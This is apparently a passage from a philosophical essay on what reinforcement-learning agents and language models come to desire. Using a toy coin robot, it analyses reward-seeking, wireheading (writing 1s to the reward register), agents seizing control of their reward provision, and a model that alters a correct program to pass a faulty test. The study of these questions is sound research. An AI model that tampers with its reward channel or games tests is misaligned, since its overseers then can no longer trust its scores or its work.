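Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small language model that learned to answer multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each question came with a suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's own answer was correct. When the suggestions were right only 10% or 25% of the time, the model ended up ignoring them. When they were right 75% or 90% of the time, the model ended up adopting almost every suggestion, including wrong ones, in two runs out of three. A model trained without suggestions answered 99% of the questions correctly.

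The paper calls such traits hitchhikers, but copying suggestions helped to cause the reward here. With four options, guessing gets an average reward of 0.25, while copying a suggestion that is right 75% of the time gets 0.75. On most teleosemantic theories, copying would therefore count as something that training selected for. In the third run of each set, the model didn't come to depend on the suggestions, even though the reward rule and the reliability of the suggestions were the same, so the reward rule did not determine which of two rewarded strategies the model adopted.

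In December 2026, Apollo Research published a broader framework in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It aims to replace verbal arguments about what training favours with quantities that people can check, and the researchers tested it on several models and training set-ups. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training should favour strategies that work across many environments. Seeking reward is such a strategy, so the prediction is directly relevant to the reply to Turner.

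An earlier essay, *Physics of RL*, gives a toy model of why that might happen. Each attempt at a task either involves reasoning about how to get reward or goes at the task directly, and both approaches improve with practice. The essay's equations resemble the standard ones for competing types in a population, which in their simplest form are

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{q}{1-q} = A ,$$

where $q$ is the share of attempts that involve reasoning about reward and $A$ is the advantage in success rate that such reasoning brings.

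A simplified example shows the effect of varying the training environments. Suppose that 1% of attempts initially involve reasoning about reward, and that this reasoning raises the success rate by 0.2. In any one environment, the advantage disappears after 10 units of practice, because by then the direct approach works equally well. Suppose also that the habit of reasoning about reward carries over fully from one environment to the others, and that the whole training run lasts 50 units.

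| Environments | Units during which the advantage lasts | Final share of reward-seeking attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 7% |
| 3 | 30 | 80% |
| 5 | 50 | over 99% |

Direct skills start from scratch in each environment, while the general habit of seeking reward keeps growing. In the essay's simulations, the rarer reward-seeking was at the start, the more environments it needed to become dominant, and the relation was roughly linear on a log-log plot.

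The result depends almost entirely on how well the habit carries over between environments. If it didn't carry over at all, each environment would give it only its own 10 units, and its share would be 7% everywhere. Readers of the essay pointed out that drives specific to a context may make the best strategies there easier to find, and that arithmetic carries over very well without being a form of reward-seeking. An interest in what the user wants might carry over just as well. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, rewarded language models for beneficial behaviour in realistic scenarios and found improvements on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas outside the training. So broad traits can spread without any sign that they concern reward, although a model that cared about its grader might also do well on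 benchmarks that looked like tests. Direct measurements of reward-seeking are mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that it grew during training, but vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, did not find the effect in an open model.

Even if varied training does favour thinking about reward, "reward" may cover several contents. In the discussion of the essay, its author explains that the model doesn't distinguish between a system that thinks about what the grader wants, one that thinks about what will update its weights, and one that pursues a number in a particular memory location. These correspond to different links in the coin robot's chain. A theory of which traits spread can treat them as one trait as long as they lead to the same behaviour in training, but a theory of content must distinguish them even then.

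### Pretraining, fine-tuning and reward

The coin robot learned everything from reward, but a language model usually goes through several kinds of training, and each can give the model's internal states functions. In pretraining, the algorithm adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the next word of existing texts. Butlin counts this as close to supervised learning, since the model's predictions don't affect which text comes next. A pretrained model then has states with functions but no goals of its own. One such state might be active when a text is about graders, and its function would be to help predict such texts.

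Fine-tuning on sample answers adds further functions, again by comparing single outputs with the correct ones. In reward training, by contrast, each word the model writes becomes part of its next input, and the score may depend on the whole answer. By Butlin's criterion, a language model could first acquire goals at this stage.

Dretske's account of recruitment fits this sequence well. If a model already has a state that is about graders when reward training begins, training may give that state control over what the model writes, just as it gave the bird's state about flies control over pecking. Reward would then make the state function as a goal, though its content came from pretraining.

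It is less clear whether a state keeps its old function once it has a new use. Feathers probably kept animals warm before they helped any of them fly, and they now do both. Some philosophers of biology count only recent selection, so a part loses a function when selection stops maintaining it. This makes sense for animals, because mutations gradually degrade traits that selection no longer maintains. But a network's weights stay the same until an update changes them, so a disposition from pretraining can survive reward training just because no reward depended on it. A theory of function must specify whether a disposition that persists in this way keeps its original function.

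The earlier stages also affect which of several equally successful aims reward training strengthens. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes a tendency for the rich to get richer, and the update formula shows how it works. Suppose that a model approaches programming tasks in three ways. In 60% of its attempts it aims at a working program, in 20% it aims at a high score, and in 20% it gives up. The first two approaches always earn 1 and the third earns 0, so the average reward is 0.8. With a step size of 1, the expected change in an approach's score is its probability times the difference between its reward and the average:

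- aiming at a working program: 0.6 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.12
- aiming at a high score: 0.2 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.04
- giving up: 0.2 × (0 − 0.8) = −0.16

An attempt of either kind earns the same reward, but the first approach gains three times as much as the second. If pretraining and fine-tuning had reversed the proportions of these two approaches, the same rewards would have favoured the aim of scoring well. In both models, the weights would have survived because they led to reward, so that fact can't make one model's goal about programs and the other's about scores.

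## Content from error correction: value estimates and reward as evidence

On Buckner's forward-looking theory, a state is about whatever the system reliably gets better information about by responding to its own prediction errors. Buckner looks to the state's future because its history may not settle what it is about.

### The forward-looking theory

Suppose a state N currently goes with a set of features F in an environment E. N's content is the property that N is systematically likely to indicate better in E as a result of properly functioning error-correction learning, "if it is revised at all".

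In one of Buckner's examples, a plastic decoy sets off an animal's duck state. The animal has learned to expect quacking and feathers, but neither appears. It then gives more weight to quacking and less to the features that ducks share with decoys. After enough such corrections, ducks still set off the state but decoys no longer do. On the forward-looking theory, the state was already about ducks when the decoy set it off, so the animal had made a mistake.

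Unlike Dretske's early theory, this one doesn't need a learning period free of mistakes. Buckner's three-year-old daughter saw her first tiger at a zoo and called it a big kitty. She had never been any better at telling cats from tigers, so an earlier period of perfect correlation can't explain why she was wrong. But she was very likely to learn the difference by correcting her idea of cats.

Buckner models the learning process as a network that predicts its own next sensory input, compares the prediction with what arrives, and adjusts its weights to reduce the difference. The network has fewer units in the middle than at either end, so it can't memorize everything and has to separate patterns that predict different things and merge patterns that predict the same things. A revision that brings a state closer to a stable cluster of features, such as those of ducks, reduces later errors and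 tends to last, while a revision in the other direction causes more errors, which lead to further revisions.

The theory also suggests experiments. Ravens guard their hidden food when a rival is watching, but researchers disagreed for years about whether ravens represent seeing or only the direction of a rival's gaze. Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner trained ravens to steal food after spying through a peephole. When the ravens later hid food near an open peephole and heard recorded sounds of another raven, they guarded it as if a rival were watching, although there was no gaze to observe. An animal that can start using a new cue this way is probably tracking what the cues have in common. Frogs, by contrast, keep snapping at pellets however often they get no food. Buckner allows their signals only simpler kinds of content, which come from evolution or basic conditioning.

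### Objections

Buckner gives the same answer to two objections to this definition. The definition can look circular, because it explains content by error and an error seems to be a failure to fit the content. It can also seem to let the future affect the present. Buckner replies that the animal compares the quacking it expected with the sounds it hears, which it can do in the present without comparing its duck state with ducks or with the state's eventual content.

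Another objection is that any revision would count as correct just because the system made it. Buckner replies that a bad revision produces more prediction errors, so the content depends on where revisions stabilize, not on any single revision. There may sometimes be no unique stable point. Buckner accepts that a child's state could lie midway between cats and tigers and later split in two.

The answer to the circularity objection assumes that the expected quacking and the sounds already have content of a simpler kind. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) makes the related complaint that teleosemantics explains which content a state has but presupposes that it has some. The forward-looking theory needs another theory to explain the content it starts from. In the robot's case, it starts from the reading of the register, and it matters whether that reading is about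 a touched coin or only about a closed switch.

### Two updates of a value estimate

Value estimates are predictions, so the theory should apply to them. The usual way to train one is temporal-difference learning. After each step from a situation $s$ to the next situation $s'$, with reward $r$ on the way, the algorithm makes the change

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,\bigr] ,$$

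where $\alpha$ is the step size. The expression in brackets, the temporal-difference error, has the same form as the error that DQN, the Atari-playing system, learns from.

Let $\gamma$ be 0.9 and $\alpha$ be 0.1, and suppose the robot's estimate is 0.50 in the middle of the corridor and 0.80 beside the coin.

1. The robot rolls from the middle to the coin's side, and the register stays at 0. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.80 − 0.50, or 0.22, so the estimate for the middle rises to 0.522.
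2. The robot touches the coin, the register shows a 1 and the run ends. The error is 1 − 0.80, or 0.20, so the estimate for the place beside the coin rises to 0.82.

If the switch had jammed at the second step, the error would have been −0.80 and the estimate would have fallen to 0.72, even though the robot still touched the coin.

The errors average out to zero when each estimate equals the expected reward of the next step plus the discounted estimate that follows it. When this holds at every step, $V$ equals the expected discounted sum of future rewards. If the switch jams on one touch in ten, the estimate beside the coin settles around 0.9 and the estimate in the middle around 0.81. If $V$ were an estimate of touched coins, the correct values would be 1 and 0.9, because the robot touches the coin every time. On Buckner's theory, then, $V$ seems to be about what the register will show.

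Rusanen and colleagues similarly argued in 2021 that value states represent expected cumulative reward, not things in the environment. Shea's account of these systems fits with this. *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing* describes him as holding that the error signal indicates how inaccurate the estimate of expected reward is, and so represents something about another representation.

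The animal's duck state can be about ducks, even though the animal checks it against quacks and feathers, because the animal has more than one cue. A recording of quacking can mislead it once, but the missing feathers will correct the mistake. The robot's algorithm can check $V$ only against the 1s in the register, so its revisions follow the register wherever the coin and the register disagree, and there is no similar reason to say that $V$ is about touched coins.

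These revisions also may not belong to the system in the way the theory requires. Buckner excludes supervised learning because an outside source supplies the right answers, and a theory of content is supposed to explain what makes an answer right. Temporal-difference learning is a mixed case. At the first step above, the estimate rose because of the network's own later estimate, but the 1 at the second step came from a switch that an engineer had installed.

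Even if $V$ is about reward, the robot's goal may not be. A prediction of reward is more like the detective's record than the shopping list, unless the system uses it to choose what to do. Some systems use it this way. *Reward Function Design* points out that in architectures with separate parts for acting and for estimating value, elaborate plans generally depend on the learned estimate rather than the reward function, and that the estimate diverges from the reward function outside the training conditions. Other systems choose actions without using any explicit value, although Fox and Loewenstein (2025), in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, argue that even these are not value-free. If the coin robot's policy works this second way, the content of $V$ doesn't settle the content of G.

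### Reward as evidence

The argument from the vanishing error assumes that an estimate is about the signal that corrects it. Depth perception is a counterexample. Signals from the retina correct a person's estimate of how far away a tree is, but the estimate is about the distance, not the retina. In *Evidentialism about Reward* (2026), de Font-Reaulx argues that reward signals likewise correct estimates that are about value, not about the signals.

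The proposal is meant to solve a puzzle about people and other animals. Whatever serves as their reward must be simple enough for an innate signal to carry, and must also be what they are ultimately after. If reward is the innate signal produced by food, sex and injury, it is simple enough, but then love and science are only means to more of the signal, and the best life is one spent pressing a button that produces it. If reward is instead achieving goals such as proving a theorem, it is plausibly what people are ultimately after, but they acquire such goals by learning, and that learning would itself need a target.

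De Font-Reaulx separates the two roles. Reward signals are innate and simple, and they provide evidence about a hidden quantity called basic value, which the mind tries to estimate and get more of. Other evidence bears on the same quantity, so someone who wants a doughnut may want it less after reading that it has 600 calories. Basic value needn't exist outside the mind. De Font-Reaulx imagines a man who pursues holiness, and we can fully explain his behaviour even if nothing in the world is holy. In the dissertation *The Pursuit of Value*, de Font-Reaulx generalizes the idea, claiming that rational agents don't determine the value of an option, just as they don't determine its weight.

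Formally, the standard decision process has a single reward $r$, and the modified one replaces it with two things. A hidden parameter $\theta$ fixes the basic value $u_\theta(s,a,s')$ of each step. The agent never sees $\theta$, but after each step it receives an observation $o$ with probability $P(o \mid s,a,s',\theta)$. It starts with a probability $b(\theta)$ for each hypothesis and revises it by Bayes' rule:

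$$b_{\text{new}}(\theta) \propto P(o \mid s,a,s',\theta)\; b(\theta) .$$

The agent then chooses actions by their expected long-run basic value, averaged over the hypotheses. If its model is correct and the evidence isn't systematically misleading, its beliefs converge on the true $\theta$.

An agent can also do without Bayes' rule and put $o$ into the temporal-difference update in place of $r$. If it keeps a separate estimate for each situation, a sufficient condition for convergence on the true values is that the signal be right on average for every kind of step:

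$$\mathbb{E}[\,o \mid s,a,s'\,] = u_{\theta^*}(s,a,s') ,$$

where $\theta^*$ is the true parameter. A signal that reads 0.7 half the time and 1.3 the other half for a step worth 1 meets the condition. The condition fails if basic value is healthy eating and the signal is sugar, and the estimates then don't converge on the value of healthy eating. It also fails for the coin robot if some corridors contain steel washers, since a washer is worth 0 but always produces a 1.

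This result gives little support to the view that an ordinary temporal-difference learner represents basic value. When the condition holds, expected signal and expected basic value are equal, so convergence can't show which of them $V$ is about. The estimates follow the signal rather than basic value when the condition fails. The Bayesian agent behaves differently because its model of how observations arise allows for the signal to be wrong.

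### Would such an agent leave the register alone?

De Font-Reaulx claims that a rational agent of this kind would not wirehead, because wireheading would mean "deliberately generating misleading evidence about its own optimization target". A manufactured reward is like an optical illusion, which people can disregard once they know its source.

A temporal-difference learner cannot disregard a false reward signal. Suppose the robot is on a metal plate that writes a 1 to the register, and its value estimate for that place is 0. The error is 1, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the estimate rises to 0.1, and after many visits it approaches 1. The forum commenter paul dfr describes ordinary temporal-difference learning as the special case of evidentialism in which the signal is perfectly accurate and the agent knows it. An agent that treats the signal this way takes even a false 1 as evidence that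 the place is good.

An agent that uses reward only as evidence about value can still wirehead. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) shows this with a chess-playing agent that considers two hypotheses about what its designers value. The first, which the agent gives a probability of 2/3, assigns −1 to a lost game, and the second assigns 1. Both assign 0 to a neutral position. The agent can also set its sensor to always read 1. If it loses and the sensor reads 1, only the second hypothesis fits, so the agent becomes certain that losing is worth 1. It therefore prefers to lose with the sensor set this way. Everitt and Hutter proved that an unconstrained agent of this type values every action exactly as an ordinary reward maximizer does.

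The agent's mistake is to take the reading at face value although it knows it fixed the sensor. A fixed sensor reads 1 on either hypothesis, so the reading should leave the probabilities at 2/3 and 1/3. Losing then has an expected value of 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1, or −1/3, so the neutral position is better. De Font-Reaulx's agent would reach this answer if its model included the effect of fixing the sensor. Everitt and Hutter considered such a design but feared that in most settings it would be too hard to specify how each state of the world distorts the signal. They instead barred the agent from any action whose predicted rewards differ from those it would expect given its beliefs about value. That rule excludes losing with the sensor fixed at 1, because the agent is certain the sensor will read 1 but believes there is only a 1/3 chance that losing is worth 1.

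People seem to have at least a rough model of their own reward signals. In a forum discussion, Lorell considers someone who feels disgust when eating ant larvae. Learning that the aversion to ants in the mouth is innate makes the disgust weaker evidence about that person's values, just as learning that the sprinklers were on last night makes wet pavement weaker evidence of rain. A comment on *reward is the evidence from which we learn about our values* applies the same reasoning to a sadist who enjoys hurting people and can attribute the pleasure to wiring instead of concluding that hurting people is valuable. Both people need to know about the other cause of the signal before they can discount it.

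An agent may have no way to find out that its reward is corrupted. For example, standing in the shower might short-circuit a house robot's sensor and give it the maximum reward. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) compared an agent that maximizes observed reward with one that uses observed reward only as evidence of true reward. They proved that, for some classes of environment, both do almost as badly as possible in the worst case, even if only a few situations are corrupt and the agent can move about freely. With ten situations that might be corrupt, each agent's worst-case loss averages 0.9 per step, out of a possible 1. After exploring, the second agent settles in whichever situation seems best, but the same readings could have come from a world in which that situation is the worst. It ends up with a corrupted reward because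 it can't recognize one, not because it deliberately deceives itself. This worst-case result doesn't show that such agents usually fail.

According to Everitt and colleagues, an agent in ordinary reinforcement learning learns the reward of a situation only while it is in that situation, so nothing contradicts the reading in the shower. They propose letting the agent learn about situations without being in them, for example from stories, from watching an expert or from occasional careful human evaluations. If at most $q$ situations distort what the agent observes, it can learn the true reward of a situation by observing it from one situation known to be safe, or from more than $2q$ situations, since most of the readings must then be correct. The missing feathers correct the duck state in much the same way.

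Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, raise a problem that a better model of the sensor doesn't solve. An agent that learns its goal from rewards may conclude that sending the reward itself satisfied its designers, and no observation can refute that. Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.9 to touched coins having value and 0.1 to 1s in the register having value. In the next 100 steps, it can either touch five coins or hold the register at 1 throughout.

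| Plan | Worth if coins matter (0.9) | Worth if 1s matter (0.1) | Expected worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touch five coins | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Hold the register at 1 | 0 | 100 | 10 |

The robot takes over the register even though it thinks coins are nine times as likely to be what matters. On the second hypothesis, the 1s are the thing of value and not evidence of something else, so the robot isn't misleading itself. It would prefer the coins only if the probability of the second hypothesis were below 0.05. paul dfr's comment suggests that uncertainty about the signal would make an agent hesitate before doing anything irreversible. But waiting is useful only if later evidence could settle the matter, and Cohen and colleagues argue that for their idealized agent it couldn't.

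De Font-Reaulx's claim therefore holds for an agent that gives almost no weight to the hypothesis that the signal is itself the value, and that has a good model of when the signal goes wrong. Evolution may have given people something like this prior and this model. A language model's training text includes descriptions of broken sensors and faulty scoring programs, so it could recognize many corrupted rewards, but it could use this information either to discount a false score or to obtain one.

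### Frozen networks

Once an engineer freezes the weights, temporal-difference errors no longer change anything. Buckner bases content on the agent's own abilities and refuses to ascribe contents that go beyond what the agent could ever learn to discriminate. On a strict reading of these requirements, the original robot with frozen weights is like the frog. It will roll up to bottle caps for as long as it runs, and G has no forward-looking content. The phrase "if it is revised at all" might seem to cover this case, because G would follow the register if training resumed. But the ability to correct G would then belong to the training algorithm and not to the robot.

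Some networks with frozen weights do correct themselves, through changes in their activations during a task. The slot-machine network that Wang and colleagues trained is an example. The theory has to be extended to cover such changes, because learning in Buckner's model changes the weights. If the extension is legitimate, the states that track the machines are about each machine's payout as measured by the reward input, the network's only source of correction.

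A robot with more senses could provide more evidence of what its goal is about. Suppose its weights are frozen, but it carries information from one moment to the next. It also has a metal detector and receives the register's reading as an input. It rolls onto a plate that writes a 1 to the register, but the detector and camera find no coin. If the robot avoids such plates for the rest of the run, it has treated the 1 as an error. If it keeps returning to them, its corrections lead towards the register.

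The same comparison is possible for a language model that writes a program, runs tests and revises the program when one fails. Suppose one test mistakenly requires a wrong output. A model that changes a correct program to pass the test is correcting towards passed tests, while one that leaves the program alone and points out the faulty test is correcting towards a working program. An experimenter would also have to check that the failed test caused the revision, since a model's answers can improve for other reasons, as they did in Kwon and colleagues' experiments. Corrections held only in activations disappear when the task ends, so a short task may not give a state enough time to become stable around anything.

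## What satisfies a desire: success semantics and wireheading

In *The Analysis of Mind* (1921), the British philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed that what an animal desires is whatever brings its restless activity to an end. He doubted the common-sense view that a desire starts with a thought of its object, because a bird building its first nest can't foresee the chicks it will feed there. He thought that discomfort pushes an animal into a series of movements, which he called a behaviour-cycle. The movements continue until some result ends them and the animal is quiet for a while. That result is the purpose of the cycle, and the animal desires it for as long as the cycle lasts. For example, a hungry animal desires food because it stays restless until it has eaten.

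Only experience shows what will end a discomfort, so people can be wrong about what they want. Russell imagines someone who has been jilted by a lover. They want revenge but are too proud to admit it, so they decide that they want to travel round the world. They find travel disappointing until they hear that their former lover has been jilted too, and then they find it delightful.

Ludwig Wittgenstein, once Russell's student, objected that if he wanted to eat an apple and a punch in the stomach took away his appetite, Russell's theory would imply that he had wanted the punch. Griffin (2015), in *Russell's Neutral Monist Theory of Desire*, points out that Russell had used much the same argument in 1913 against William James's theory of knowledge. In Russell's example, a man sets off for the next street to find his dog and falls into a coal cellar, where the dog has also fallen. He has found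 the dog, but he didn't know where it was. If the dog weren't in the cellar, the fall would still end the search, and Russell's later theory would imply that the man had wanted to fall.

Russell could defend his definition in two ways. The first is to point out that it mentions movements "tending to cause" a result, and looking for apples doesn't tend to end in a punch. Griffin replies that we would have to know which behaviour is apple-seeking before we could work out how it tends to end, but on Russell's theory we identify the behaviour by how it ends. This defence also wrongly implies that an incompetent police force that usually lets criminals escape wants them to escape. The second defence is to exclude cycles that something interrupts. But suppose a man goes to the fruit bowl for a banana, finds none and eats an apple. He moves just like a man who wanted an apple from the start, so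 we would have to know his purpose to tell that his search for a banana was cut short.

### A robot that writes its own 1s

Wireheading has the same form as the punch, because it ends a desire without bringing about what the desire seemed to be for. Suppose that the coin robot receives its register as an input and has learned to stop once the register shows a 1. An engineer now adds an output that writes to the register directly. Ten steps from a coin, the robot uses this output to write a 1. G goes quiet, and the robot stays where it is. There are at least four ways to describe what happened:

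- The robot got what it wanted, because either a touched coin or a 1 would satisfy G.
- G was for touching a coin, and the 1 extinguished it without satisfying it, as the punch did with the wish for an apple.
- G was for touching a coin and is unsatisfied, but the robot falsely believes that it has touched one.
- G was for the 1 all along, and coins were only a way to get it.

Baumann, in *Ludwig's Punch and Bertie's Comeback*, separates three easily confused events: the desire ends, its owner feels relief, and what was desired comes about. Someone can eat the ham sandwich they wanted and still be hungry, or feel better after a cheese sandwich they didn't ask for. A desire's satisfaction condition concerns only whether what was desired comes about.

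Baumann suggests that Russell could exclude the punch by requiring that the relief result from behaviour that the discomfort caused. This would also exclude a falling branch that happens to scratch someone's itchy elbow. It wouldn't exclude wireheading, because the robot itself wrote the 1 while G was active.

On Russell's definition, the robot wanted the 1, because the 1 ended the cycle. But Russell also described something close to wireheading in people. Someone who wants their work to be the wonder of the age can get much of the same satisfaction by the "much easier operation" of believing that it is. Russell called this a desire for beliefs, and held that satisfying it never completely ends the original discomfort. By that standard, the robot had wanted more than the 1 if it wrote a 1 and soon started rolling towards the coin again.

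### From true beliefs to successful actions

Frank Ramsey used success to explain belief. In a 1927 passage that Nanay quotes in *Success semantics*, Ramsey considers a chicken that avoids a kind of caterpillar after unpleasant experiences with it. Avoiding the caterpillars is useful if and only if they are poisonous, so we can say that the chicken believes they are poisonous. In 1990, Jamie Whyte developed this idea into a general theory, now called success semantics. According to Whyte's principle, as Chandler (2006) states it in *Whyte on desire fulfilment conditions*, a belief's truth condition is the state of affairs that would be enough for the resulting action to satisfy any desire the belief combines with.

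For example, suppose a corridor has a single coin at one end, and the robot has an inner state B. B makes the robot roll right when combined with a desire to touch the coin, and left when combined with a desire to park at the empty end. Both actions succeed if the coin is at the right-hand end and fail if it is at the left. So B is the belief that the coin is at the right-hand end.

Success also depends on things that B is presumably not about, such as a clear path. According to Shojaeenejad's *Success Semantics* (2017), Nanay answers that a true belief only has to make success more probable. If a crate blocks the path on one run in ten, rolling right reaches the coin 90% of the time when B is true and never when B is false. González de Prado Salas argues in *Still Unsuccessful* (2018) that such revisions do not solve the theory's problems.

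A more basic difficulty is that we can't work out what B is about until we know what the robot wants. We can see why from the aluminium coins, which couldn't close the switch, and the steel washers, which could. Suppose the robot rolls right to satisfy a desire D.

| What is at the right-hand end | B, if D is for touching a coin | B, if D is for a 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Steel coin | True | True |
| Aluminium coin | True | False |
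| Steel washer | False | True |

Rolling right fits both interpretations of D, and each gives B a different truth condition. We could define a desire as being for whatever the agent would bring about if the beliefs guiding it were true, but then beliefs and desires would each get their content from the other. Shojaeenejad observes that the two definitions together establish only that two kinds of state combine to cause behaviour, and that states of one kind acquire some property when states of the other kind have some property. The definitions don't even establish which kind is belief.

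### Whyte's normal rewards

In "The Normal Rewards of Success" (1991), Whyte tried to break the circle by starting with a few basic desires whose contents don't depend on beliefs. He kept Russell's idea that getting what you want makes the desire go away, and added that it reinforces whatever you did to get it. If you crave chocolate and get some from the fridge, the craving ends and you become more likely to go to the fridge the next time you have it. Sour milk can end your hunger, but it won't make you reach for sour milk the next time you are hungry. Whyte's theory depends on what would reinforce an action, not on what has done so in the past, so even Swampman could have basic desires.

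The basic desires would then give beliefs their contents, and those beliefs would give other desires theirs. One such desire is the desire to be cremated, which nobody can act on again once it has been satisfied. Chandler objects that this second stage can't begin. To find a belief's content, we need to know the contents of all the desires it could combine with, including the desires whose contents the belief was meant to explain.

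Requiring reinforcement excludes the punch but not the written 1. Suppose that when G is active, the robot has a 5% chance of writing to the register and a 95% chance of rolling to the coin. With a step size of 1, the update formula raises the chance of writing to 26% after a single written 1, and to 77% after three in a row. Rolling to the coin also produces a 1, but ten steps later, so a discount factor of 0.9 reduces its value to 0.35. If the engineer deactivates G by resetting the robot, the register stays at 0 and the chances don't change. The reset, like the punch, therefore fails to reinforce behaviour, while the written 1 meets both of Whyte's conditions and reinforces behaviour more strongly than the coin does.

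Whyte noticed a similar problem with imitation cherries. Someone who wants real cherries but can't taste the difference will stop wanting them after eating the imitations, and will go back to the same seller. Shojaeenejad's example is closer to the register case. An investor sends money to a fraudulent service and sees the figures rise on a screen. Seeing them rise quiets the investor's desire to get richer and encourages the investor to send more, although the money is gone.

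Whyte answered that a desire is for what would have these effects under normal conditions, meaning that the effects would remain however much the agent's perception improved. If the cherry-eater had a finer palate and the investor could see the real accounts, the imitations and the figures would lose their effect. Whyte didn't define normal conditions as the usual ones, because people can be wrong most of the time.

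It is unclear what this implies for the robot. A perfect camera wouldn't change how strongly a written 1 reinforces writing, because the training algorithm reads the register, not the image. This suggests that G is for the 1. But we could also regard the switch and the register as a sense organ for coins. If the engineer improved that organ until it registered only real touches, the robot could no longer get a 1 by writing it. To choose between these readings, we would have to know already whether the register is a sense organ or the thing wanted, which is what we were trying to find out. Anandi Hattiangadi made this general objection in 2007, arguing that we can't decide what counts as an improvement without assuming what the agent wants.

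Shojaeenejad solves this by starting with immediate desires for the agent's own experiences, such as a chocolate-like taste. Imitation chocolate satisfies this desire as well as real chocolate does, so there is no error to explain. In the robot, however, the closest thing to the taste is the 1 in the register. If the robot's most basic desires are of this kind, wireheading satisfies them completely.

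### Desires with functions

Papineau and Millikan appeal to a desire's history instead of imagining better perception. On their view, a desire is for the effect it has the function of producing. It may rarely produce that effect, and it may disappear for many other reasons, so the punch is not a problem for them. The main objection is that the effect that explains why a desire exists need not be what anyone wants. Sexual desire presumably evolved because it led to offspring, but a couple who use contraception don't think their desire has gone unsatisfied. As with the frog's signal, the theory needs a rule for choosing an effect earlier in the causal chain.

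The robot had never written to its register before the engineer added the new output. If G's function is to get the robot to a coin, as Papineau's rule about specific effects suggests, writing the 1 extinguished G without satisfying it. If G's function is to produce 1s, the robot satisfied G in a new way.

The answer may also change over time. If the training algorithm keeps running while the robot writes a thousand 1s, the state that leads it to write them will by then persist because of those 1s. If only recent selection determines what a desire is for, a state that started as a desire for coins could become a desire for 1s. Writing a 1 would then satisfy the robot's desire the thousandth time, although the same action would not have satisfied it the first time.

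### Reinforcers and rewards

In *Explaining Behavior*, Dretske bases his account of desire on learning. Water makes a thirsty rat more likely to repeat what it has just done, but it has no such effect on a rat that has drunk its fill. Dretske counts thirst as a desire for water because thirst makes the rat receptive to water as a reinforcer. But the reinforcer can be hard to identify. A hungry rat will work for saccharin, which is sweet but doesn't feed it, so it is unclear whether the rat wanted food or sweetness.

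The robot's reinforcer seems to be the 1, since a touched coin affects the update only through the register. If so, the robot wanted 1s all along. But water also reinforces the rat's behaviour only through signals in its brain, and Dretske treats the water as the reinforcer and the signals as part of the mechanism, so he doesn't conclude that the rat wants the signals. If the register is the robot's counterpart of those signals, the reinforcer is the coin.

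Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder make a similar distinction in their reward theory of desire. They write that to desire P for its own sake is "to constitute P as a reward" (quoted in Pober 2024, *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*). A reward in this sense triggers a certain kind of learning, and it is different from the learning signal itself. For example, Juan, an inexperienced dancer, steps back at the right moment and his partner smiles. If his brain responds with a positive learning signal, Juan wants the smile, or something it signifies, such as his partner's approval. He has this desire even when he is asleep, because his reward system remains organized so that representing the smile would help produce the signal.

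In the robot, a closed switch normally produces the signal. If the closed switch represents a touched coin, the robot desires to touch coins. When it writes the 1 itself, it produces a learning signal without a reward, and its desire is unsatisfied. But the closed switch may represent only that something has pressed it, and then the robot desires pressure on the switch. Under the reward theory, a desire has the same content as the representation that triggers learning, so we need another theory to explain what that representation is about.

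One may also doubt that the robot desires anything. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on every radio he finds, but gets no pleasure from doing so and can give no reason for it. This man doesn't seem to want the radios on. The reward theory can explain why, because being disposed to turn radios on isn't enough to make their being on a reward for him. Pober asks in a footnote whether the theory could also handle a man whose reward system did send the right signal whenever he turned on a radio. The coin robot is much like that second man.

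Pober's main objection is that the reward system computes both the reward received and the reward expected, and that desires depend on the expected reward. For example, Marge expects to hate frog legs, eats them to avoid upsetting her host, and loves them. If desires depended on how her reward system responds when she eats the food, she would apparently have wanted frog legs all along. In addicts the mismatch is reversed, because their reward systems keep predicting more reward from the drug than it delivers.

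On Pober's theory, the robot's first written 1 would be a surprise, like Marge's first bite. If the robot's value estimate for writing starts at 0 and the learning rate is 0.1, five written 1s raise it to 0.41, which is more than 0.35, the correct estimate for a coin ten steps away. The robot would have acquired a desire to write 1s, but that doesn't mean it wanted 1s earlier, when it was rolling to coins.

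*Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* describes how a system might learn from reward for a long time without coming to want the reward itself. In this picture, when a reward is larger than expected, whatever the agent is thinking about becomes more desirable to it. If the robot already expects a 1 from every coin it touches, learning that the register always shows a 1 at that moment won't make the register more desirable, because the 1 is no longer a surprise. The essay calls this "Finders Keepers". But a 1 written with no coin within reach is a surprise, and could make the register itself desirable. The robot might then want both coins and 1s. An agent that wants more reward, other things equal, has what the essay calls a weak wireheading drive. An agent with a strong wireheading drive cares about nothing except reward.

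### Facts that would decide

An engineer could distinguish the four descriptions of the robot by experiment. The robot would have to be able to learn within a run what its outputs do, and to sense when it touches a coin. She would freeze the weights so that new reinforcement can't change the robot's desires, and would also test a copy of the network saved before the first 1 was written.

| Description | Does the older copy write once it knows that writing gives a 1? | Does the older copy stop after touching a coin if the register stays at 0? | After writing a 1, does the robot start again when it sees that the coin is untouched? |
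|---|---|---|---|
| Either a coin or a 1 would satisfy G | Yes | Yes | No |
| The 1 extinguished G unsatisfied | No | Yes | No |
| G is unsatisfied, and the robot believes otherwise | No | Yes | Yes |
| G was for the 1 all along | Yes | No | No |

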